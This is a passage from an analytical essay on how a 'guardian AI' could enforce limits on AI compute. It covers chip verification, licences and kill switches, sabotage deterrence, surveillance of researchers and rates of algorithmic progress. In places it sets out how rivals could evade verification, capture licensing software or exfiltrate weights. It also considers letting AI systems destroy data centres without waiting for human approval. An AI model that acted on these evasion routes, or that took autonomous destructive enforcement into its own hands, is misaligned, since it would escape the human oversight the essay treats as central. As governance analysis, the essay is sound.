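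Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both can inspect the splitter, which contains no electronics that could be used to cheat, and each can check the other's results on its own processors. The scheme still depends on cameras, seals or guards to reveal tampering, and on no monitored server having a connection that bypasses the taps. It doesn't cover chips that nobody has located.

A guardian can keep the work manageable by checking records at random. If 1% of the records are false and a check always exposes a false record, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Elsewhere a rival needs to succeed only once, but here it has to get past every check. Because the checks happen after the chips have been used, a rival might finish training before an audit exposes it.

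Prototypes of the parts exist, but not of the whole system. *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a network tap, relays a progress report from Amodo Design, the hardware firm developing this approach for Plan A, that only four of the 17 necessary lines of engineering work were active. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. Plan A estimates that the first round of verification hardware will cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment will add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

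Chips could also provide evidence of what they were used for. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the chip's owner cannot look into, and it can produce a signed record of what ran there. Companies already use this feature for cloud security. Ansari says it does not yet work for jobs that use many chips at once, so inspectors cannot use it to check frontier training. In another proposal, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and inspectors repeat short segments of the training to see whether they get the same result.

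### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists | Whom or what the guardian must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Established practice | The inspectors |
| Recognizing training from power and network records | Deployable now with a cooperative operator | Tested software | The operator's records |
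| Location by ping | Near-term | Prototype | The landmarks and the chip's key |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | Debugging counters; proposals for secure meters | The chip's designer and factory |
| Signed statements from the chip | Needs research | Product for single chips | The chip's designer and factory |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | Proposal | The saved records and a neutral computer |
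| Off-switch in the chip | Needs research | Proposal | The factory and whoever holds the codes |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | Proposal | Enough of the governments |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip metering, which would then need about 4 more years to spread widely enough to be useful. If the companies had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, wide coverage would arrive between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, chipmaking might be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require a meter on every new chip. Plan A's deal begins in 2029 and could not rely on such chips at first, so equipment that fits existing servers is a more realistic basis for it.

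Ansari argues that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard suits governments that have time to protest and negotiate. A guardian would also need to stop the chips before the owner had finished using them.

### Licenses, shutdown and seizure

The mildest remedy is to have a cloud company suspend a customer's account, which cloud companies do routinely. If the rival owns the chips, the guardian needs another way to control them.

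One option is offline licensing, a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed if its license expires without renewal. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea is already commercial. Disconnecting a licensed chip from the network would not help a rival, because the chip needs renewals to stay at full speed. A rival could evade a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chip, because the chip keeps running until it receives the command.

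Licenses would have to be short. With thirty-day licenses, 1,000 H100s at full speed could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP before the licenses lapsed, more than Scher and colleagues' treaty allows for an entire training run. One-day licenses would restrict the same chips to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but 100,000 H100s would still pass the treaty's limit in three hours. Short licenses also make faults more disruptive. If every license lasted a day, a licensing system failure of more than a day would drastically slow every licensed chip in the world.

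Chips already sold have no such locks, so the guardian would need to cut off their power or seize them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares seizure to collecting back taxes, and licensing to withholding tax from a paycheck. Seizure requires no new technology, but a government would have to send people into the building where the chips are kept, possibly by force.

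Destroying the chips is the surest remedy and the hardest to reverse. Some designs would destroy a chip automatically by blowing tiny fuses inside it when its enclosure detects an intrusion.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A warns that if its deal collapsed, the world would have far more compute than when the deal began, so a new race to superintelligence would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. It therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centers the other has built since signing, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

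In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes two ways the United States and China could gain the ability to disable each other's chips. Each country's new chips could require a regular code from the other to keep working. Since politicians may suspect a hidden flaw in the codes, each country could also build its new data centers somewhere the other could easily seize them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If Chinese troops moved in on the American data centers, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be seized, so China could put them out of use without firing missiles at Virginia.

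Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what happens if nobody uses these powers. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

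Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the chips in time, but it worries more that they would choose not to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also deter them from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. It would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has a little under twice China's compute in 2040, but ten times as much of the older compute that both keep in storage, safe from destruction. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and with retaliation the two countries would lose most of their physical economies.

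Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would have an enormous cost and says it should, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He argues that they should do it only to stop something worse. If they are not frightened enough to act, he thinks the danger is probably smaller than that of today's race, and the world has at least had several more years to prepare.

This reply works only if governments fear the right things. A government that wrongly believed a rival's project was safe would let it go ahead, and the extra compute would leave less time to correct the mistake. Forethought's alternative bans new data centers and lets algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo concedes much of this criticism and calls the alternative very reasonable, but still leans toward the original plan, partly because governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm.

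### Deterrence by sabotage

A threat to disable chips could also work without a deal or special hardware. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the bid, using methods that range from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centers. States that expect such sabotage have little reason to try.

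The most damaging criticism, from AI Frontiers, is that states cannot see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also lists unclear red lines and the risk of escalation as objections. Supporters answer that the proposal describes the situation states are already in, and that it can lead to agreements on verification. They may be right that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but the sabotage could still come too late or fail.

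Sabotage would be a very poor method for a guardian with a capability cap to rely on. To break into a well-defended data center, the guardian would have to outsmart its defenders, which would require the superior intelligence that controlling compute was supposed to replace. A chip's license, by contrast, expires no matter how clever the chip's owner is.

### Giving the switch to a guardian

Because governments may hesitate to act, Forethought suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, they could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when the systems detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Those systems would be guardian AIs with a narrow job. Forethought does not develop the idea, so what follows is an inference from the plans for states. The inference holds for the hardware, because a chip needs a valid code no matter who issues it, but a guardian's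 motives and authority would differ from a state's.

A guardian could react much faster than a government. An intelligence explosion might take less than a day, in which case a government that deliberated for three days would act too late. A guardian could stop renewing licenses within seconds of a failed check. But it could not act before the evidence arrived. If auditors sampled stored traffic once a week, reacting faster would save very little time.

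A guardian's threats might also be more credible, because it has no economy of its own to lose and would not have to fear retaliation if no rival could switch off the chips it ran on. A single guardian would also avoid a problem that America and China would face if a third power caught up. If Europe put some of its data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither country could stop Europe alone.

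Governments would still have to be willing to let the guardian control the switch. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one party disable everyone's chips, and Kellerman calls the prospect of American kill switches a serious new risk for Europe. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reassure them, but it would bring back the delay. The guardian's own goals could also keep it from using the switch. Goertzel's Nanny is strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would firmly oppose, and they might well oppose shutting down much of the economy. A rival that knew this could defy the Nanny's threat of a shutdown.

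A faster guardian would also make mistakes more quickly. Suppose it checks 10,000 data centers every day and makes a wrongful shutdown in one check out of a million. It would wrongly shut down three or four data centers a year. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, AI does so much of the work that only 8% of Americans have jobs, so even one wrongful shutdown could be a disaster for the people who depended on that site.

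The guardian could limit the damage from false alarms by starting with remedies it can reverse. If it suspended a data center's licenses for six hours while an inspector checked the site, a false alarm would make the owner lose six hours of computing instead of a building full of chips. The guardian could then act on weaker evidence, which is useful if its intelligence is limited. But the suspect would still have the chips and could use them again after capturing the software that issues licenses.

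A guardian also has to decide which declared work to forbid. Matching hashes and counting operations take little intelligence, but they show only that a developer ran the experiment it said it would run. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will examine something dangerous and approve it. The plan's safeguard is to publish research logs as the work happens, so that competitors and foreign governments can object. A guardian could read the same objections, but because competitors have reasons to exaggerate, it would need to understand the research well enough to know which objections to believe.

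## Surveillance of researchers and research

A guardian that could switch off every large data center would still not control what people learn on small ones. Each discovery that lets a rival train the same model with less compute shrinks the cluster the guardian has to find. Scher and colleagues expect that, if such discoveries continue, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if someone could. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

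### Research that needs few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used one machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The sixteen H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep could do that much computing in about 42 minutes at full speed.

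Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts. But the researchers had little reason to save compute and could perhaps have managed with less. The experiments have also been growing, and if the trend continues, by 2028 a typical new method will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. Research on that scale would be easier to find. But a guardian shouldn't count on hidden research growing this way, because the trend comes from researchers with growing budgets.

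*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". Because a cluster that small is so hard to detect, a guardian would have to watch people, as Turchin's narrow AI Nanny would.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for watching everyone. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, closing every physics department would not keep the secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

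Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

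Weaker measures fail against the worst cases. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, since a handful of them could be enough to cause it. Threats of punishment don't deter people who don't mind being caught. Bostrom concludes that a general defense would need preventive policing, in which states monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

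Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. That is still more than $1 trillion a year, though he thinks savings on ordinary policing might pay for it.

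Encryption would not hide research from the tags, because they would capture whatever a researcher typed. But software that can recognize someone wiring up a bomb might not recognize a forbidden training method in a page of code. The tags would also do little to restrain governments. A state that operated them could exempt its own secret laboratory. Bostrom accepts that surveillance within countries does not solve dangerous competition between them, so he also wants global governance strong enough to bind every state.

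He has serious reservations about both. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Since a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard, in which the system runs only if several independent parties consent, and each official sees only what the job requires. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

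### Objections to the hypothesis

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is reasonable for bombs and viruses but weaker for dangerous AI, because its builders may expect it to be safe. Bostrom allows for technologies that normally responsible people would set off without meaning harm, and an AI that its makers wrongly trust would be one.

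The essay also questions whether technology has to keep advancing. If societies can choose not to develop a technology, they may not need to watch everyone who could misuse it. Bans on AI research depend on the same possibility, though they also require some surveillance.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique, treats surveillance and totalitarianism as enormous risks in themselves. After a reader pointed out that Bostrom also discusses these dangers, its author admitted to some sloppy wording and agreed that Bostrom offers only a *pro tanto* case. The remaining disagreement is about which risk is larger, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

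### Banning research and tracking researchers

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI
- methods of training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better chip designs, partly because efficient chips need less electricity and are easier to hide

Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal. An international office would divide restricted research into work it monitors and work it forbids, and could reclassify work as AI changed. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden work.

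Such controls have precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen thinks of it, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily gave up some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI would be harder to restrict than either, because thousands of people in private companies already have the knowledge.

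To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and each researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors inside organizations whose legal work was hard to tell from illegal work. Some researchers would lose their jobs because of the ban, so paying them might help. In 1994, several governments set up a center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

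All this is practical only if few people are involved. The table uses the treaty's rough estimates of how many people might matter. The last column assumes that each person has two one-day interviews a year and that each interviewer works 220 days a year.

| Group | Approximate size | Full-time interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | About 5 for every 500 people |
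| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 45 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 640 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million | 9,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million or more | 90,000 or more |

A small pool also makes secret recruitment harder to hide. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that a government might struggle to move top researchers into a covert project unnoticed. If thirty well-known people stopped publishing and moved to the same town, their former colleagues would talk about it. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers will probably keep them out of its classified research too.

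Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at exposing covert projects. American financial regulators already pay informants 10 to 30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Other methods look weaker. For example, the CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool.

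One method uses control of large data centers to make small-scale research less useful. Inspectors would review the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. A team that secretly discovered a method at small scale could then not use it in a large monitored data center without revealing it. This should suit a guardian with a capability cap, because comparing code with a list of approved methods takes less understanding than judging whether a new idea is dangerous. The proposal is for human inspectors and their software, so its suitability for a guardian is an inference, which holds only while the guardian can spot a new method disguised as an old one. The review would also miss training on hidden chips.

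Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. It also covers total effort, much of it by honest or at least cautious people, so it is weak evidence about the few people most determined to continue.

### Opening research to everyone

The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach in Plan A, which would make all AI research public so that others can object to anything dangerous.

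Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, companies would develop new models only in data centers monitored by both the United States and China. Anyone could ask an AI to search the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, and the answers would be public. Anyone could also buy computing time there and experiment on the latest models. The weights, much of the training data and a few other things would stay secret.

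A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data is meant to make the weights harder to steal. The cap alone is weak protection. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which a thief could send out in less than twelve days. However, the thief would have to outbid everyone else for the connection, and the system would publish a copy of everything sent.

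Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a practical case for openness in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). She describes preparing a report on whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. METR had to justify every question in advance by its relevance to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and publicists reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people joined the discussion, they raised considerations the group had missed.

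Cotra argues that if research were open, outsiders would not have to guess beforehand which facts mattered. Enforcement would also be easier, because competitors would notice violations and have a strong incentive to report them. Openness might slow the race as well, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to share at once. She concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China, and she expects the world to settle for less openness.

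A guardian with limited intelligence could gain a lot from this. Thousands of outside researchers would do much of the thinking that it could not do itself, and it would have to question far fewer people. The trouble is that a covert project could read the same research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different arrangements:

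- about 67% if nearly all research is public
- about 47% if researchers work inside guarded sites, but can leave, and auditors publish edited reports
- about 14% if researchers and auditors cannot leave or send information out

Even locking researchers in would not keep everything secret. The plan would therefore have governments limit the discovery of new algorithms, helped by the weaker incentive to look for them. That incentive may not weaken much. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and AI advanced quickly during years when researchers gave away many of their best ideas. Publication also can't be undone, so a government that regretted it could only stop publishing new work.

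The supplement recommends openness anyway, on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. That may be right for Plan A, in which many companies and countries have advanced AI and a small secret project starts far behind. A guardian is less able to accept the risk of covert projects, because it has to stop every rival and its capability cap keeps it from using most of what it could learn from the published research about becoming more intelligent.

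### When AI does the research

Interviews and freedom tags work only if people do the research. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but that once AI systems are good enough at research, compute alone will be enough. Barnett likewise expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective.

This change seems to be well under way. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 already matched human experts on single-chip experiments, the kind of research that hardware controls are most likely to miss. But the models only recombined known methods. For now, a rival could replace many skilled engineers with AI but might still need a person with a new idea, so the few hundred people most likely to have one are still worth tracking.

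Automation also weakens whistleblowing, the method Scher rates most highly. Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 2% chance of informing on it in a given year. A project with 100 people then has an 87% chance of producing at least one informant, while a project with five people and many copies of an AI has a 10% chance.

People object less to monitoring software than to monitoring people. A guardian could read every request to an AI on monitored chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models. But a frontier model can run on a few chips, and a rival could keep those where they aren't monitored.

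It would be safer never to create AI that can do AI research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and rejecting any model that scores too well on tests of research ability. But no test can yet establish the most a model can do, and the results for Opus 5.5 suggest that the limit would come too late for small experiments.

AI systems could help a guardian find dangerous work by reading more research logs than any human team could. They could also help a covert project turn a published idea into working code without hiring an expert, and the guardian would see only what happened in the open data centers.

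### Liberty and abuse

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods to repress opponents, suppress legitimate research or spy on people. The risk is low for whistleblower programs and high for software that records everything on a researcher's computer. A badly drafted ban could also stop harmless work, and the power to forbid teaching a subject is considerable even without access to anyone's messages.

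Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivaled power. They propose narrow legal authority, oversight by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in a panic. These replies persuade only someone who already thinks the danger is great. They also offer little protection to a dissident in a country whose government would welcome an excuse to monitor scientists.

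The burden of surveillance depends heavily on its scale. Interviewing 5,000 well-paid specialists twice a year is an imposition, but many people with security clearances accept something similar. Putting a camera on eight billion people would change everyone's life. A research ban might help keep surveillance limited to specialists, because few people need watching as long as dangerous AI requires rare skills and many chips. If some research evaded the ban and lowered those requirements, the guardian would have to watch conference attendees, then programmers, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Over a 200-year term, even slow progress in evading the ban could extend surveillance that far.

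Having a guardian AI do the surveillance might reduce some abuses. It could examine a researcher's files without showing them to an official, and it would have no career to advance or grudge to settle. But anyone who captured it would gain access to everyone's research. Requiring several independent parties to approve each search, as Bostrom suggests for his tags, would make capture less useful, though it would give suspects more time to hide their work.

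Public consent to surveillance of researchers may be harder to get than the technology for it. Bostrom's argument supports policing only for acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. AI research is legal, admired and very well paid, and many people look forward to its results. Goertzel's Nanny is inhibited against unpopular acts, so it might not watch researchers until the public came to fear their work.

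## How better algorithms reduce the compute a rival needs

Limits on chips and training runs work only while dangerous AI needs more compute than a rival can hide, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Unless a ban on efficiency research succeeds, a guardian AI has to keep lowering its compute threshold to match, so it needs a rough estimate of how fast that amount is falling.

### The yearly factor

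Analysts usually measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by r, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, it takes C / r^t after t years. If r is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Analysts usually include gains from better training data in r, along with those from better algorithms.

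Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate r. One is to pick a level of ability and measure how fast the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. The other is to fit a formula relating ability, compute and date to many models at once. Both methods need each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and a measure of ability that works for weak and strong models alike. Few models meet both conditions, so adding or dropping a handful can change the estimate a lot.

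Nobody made these estimates with a guardian in mind, so applying them to one is an inference. The inference holds for past values of r, because the compute a developer needs doesn't depend on who polices the developer. It is weaker for future values, because a guardian that restricted chips and research would change the conditions that produced the past values.

### Estimates from 3 to 60

The standard historical figure is about 3 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error L:

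L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let N and D count for more each year, so one weight in a newer model could be equivalent to several in an older one. In the best fit to the data, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, which makes r about 2.7, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 5.3.

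That method wrongly assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. One of the paper's authors later wrote for Epoch AI that correcting this assumption might make growth as much as nine times slower. If growth were nine times slower, r would be only about 1.1.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a second estimate, a factor of about 6 a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and assumed that a model's score equals k × log(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is the effect of extra compute on the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Getting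 the same rise from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer depends heavily on which model family supplies k. Using Llama 2 alone gives an r of 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. Extra compute seems to help less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. The full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but keep it because they have no good reason to drop it.

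The highest of the three estimates is a factor of 16 to 60 a year, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first reaches it. MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then fitted a line to the models that used the least compute at each level. The median r across these lines is 16, and a weighted average is 57. But each line uses only two to eight models, and the individual results range from 2 to 30,000 a year.

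| Models | Measure of ability | r | Fall in compute over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.7 | 20-fold |
| Leading models up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 220-fold |
| 2023–2025, catching up (median) | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 | 4,100-fold |
| 2023–2025, catching up (weighted average) | Index of ten benchmarks | 57 | 190,000-fold |

One critic objected that a few inefficient models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove MIRI's result. Many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms. If so, a competent model released soon afterward would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. MIRI reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

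The critic still thought the figures too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. Newer models also often "reason" at length before answering, which uses up some of the compute saved in training. The two sides disagreed less than the argument suggests, though. MIRI's guess amounted to a twentyfold fall within a year in the compute needed to match one particular Chinese model, and the critic's to about a thirteenfold fall.

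Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are some evidence that a rival could catch up quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year, though this estimate is based on one pair of models from one company.

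Epoch AI's best guess for r across all stages of training is 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. This uncertainty makes it hard for a guardian to decide how fast to lower its compute threshold. If it lowered the threshold threefold each year but r was actually 10, then after three years a rival could train the forbidden model with about 1/37 of the threshold compute.

How fast a rival's compute needs fall depends partly on when the guardian starts. If companies have already built the models it forbids, a rival only has to catch up, and it can use published methods and train on the outputs of existing models. If the guardian stopped everyone before they reached the dangerous level, a rival would have nobody to copy and would probably progress more slowly. That favors starting before the dangerous model exists.

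### Gains that appear only at large scale

A rival with few chips may get much less from new algorithms than these rates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two each. Those they tested came to less than tenfold in all, and they estimate from other papers that the remaining ones were worth less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

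Much of the missing improvement comes from the transformer, whose advantage over an older kind of network grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extend that trend to the typical large runs of 2023 and credit the switch to transformers with a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, also mostly in large runs. All the other inventions they counted contribute a factor of only about 2.6, which brings the combined factor to 3,360.

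Scale-dependent algorithms would help a guardian in two ways. First, a rival limited to small runs would gain little from many of the methods it copied. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The design might improve compute efficiency by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. Second, some of the measured progress may be a side effect of larger training runs. If developers invent nothing new but keep training larger transformers, the measured advantage over the old networks still grows each year. A guardian that stopped the growth of compute would also stop that part of the measured progress.

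Davidson thinks the second effect is small for a leading company, which probably compares each new model with one from the year before. In his example, such a company measures a gain of 3 and would still have gained 2.5 if it had kept its training compute constant. But he is asking about a company whose compute stops growing, whereas a guardian would try to push its rivals far below the frontier, where they would lose more of the gain.

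The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million weights, and the trend they found would have to hold over about five more powers of ten to reach the large training runs of 2023. They also mostly left out improvements in training data, which may matter more than the algorithms.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on many combinations of the two. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is about 44-fold, or an annual factor r of 1.9.

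This rate is well below the headline estimates, which is good news for a guardian. But the gains come from well-filtered text, which a rival can download as easily as anyone else, and sixteen H100s would finish a run of 10^19 FLOP in about ten minutes. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has no capacity to spare for bad text. If they are right, better data favors small rivals, while better network design favors large ones.

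A cruder comparison gives a similar rate. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that nanochat, a hobbyist-scale program, now matches GPT-2 for $73. He attributes a factor of 6 in that saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years again works out to a factor of about 1.9 a year. He guesses that the 100 is the product of a factor of 8 from data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from better use of the hardware.

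Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find if they had few chips. Barnett suggests that strict limits could turn research toward methods that need little compute to develop and suit small systems. Nine of the 36 improvements he cataloged needed almost no compute to test, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models took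 considerably less.

At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under four months. A data center of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and only if nobody is hiding it. But 10^26 FLOP is still a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep under the treaty would need about 200 years to reach it. The disclosure is therefore much worse for a guardian with a lax threshold than for one with a strict threshold.

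According to Kaplan, public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for some models that he now thinks took less than 10^26. A guardian that relied on public estimates would have set its threshold too high. It could avoid this error by requiring companies to report their compute and methods, but covert projects would not comply.

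Anthropic wants a lower threshold too. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), IT之家 reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, so since June Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10^25. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, which would raise r above any estimate based on the past.

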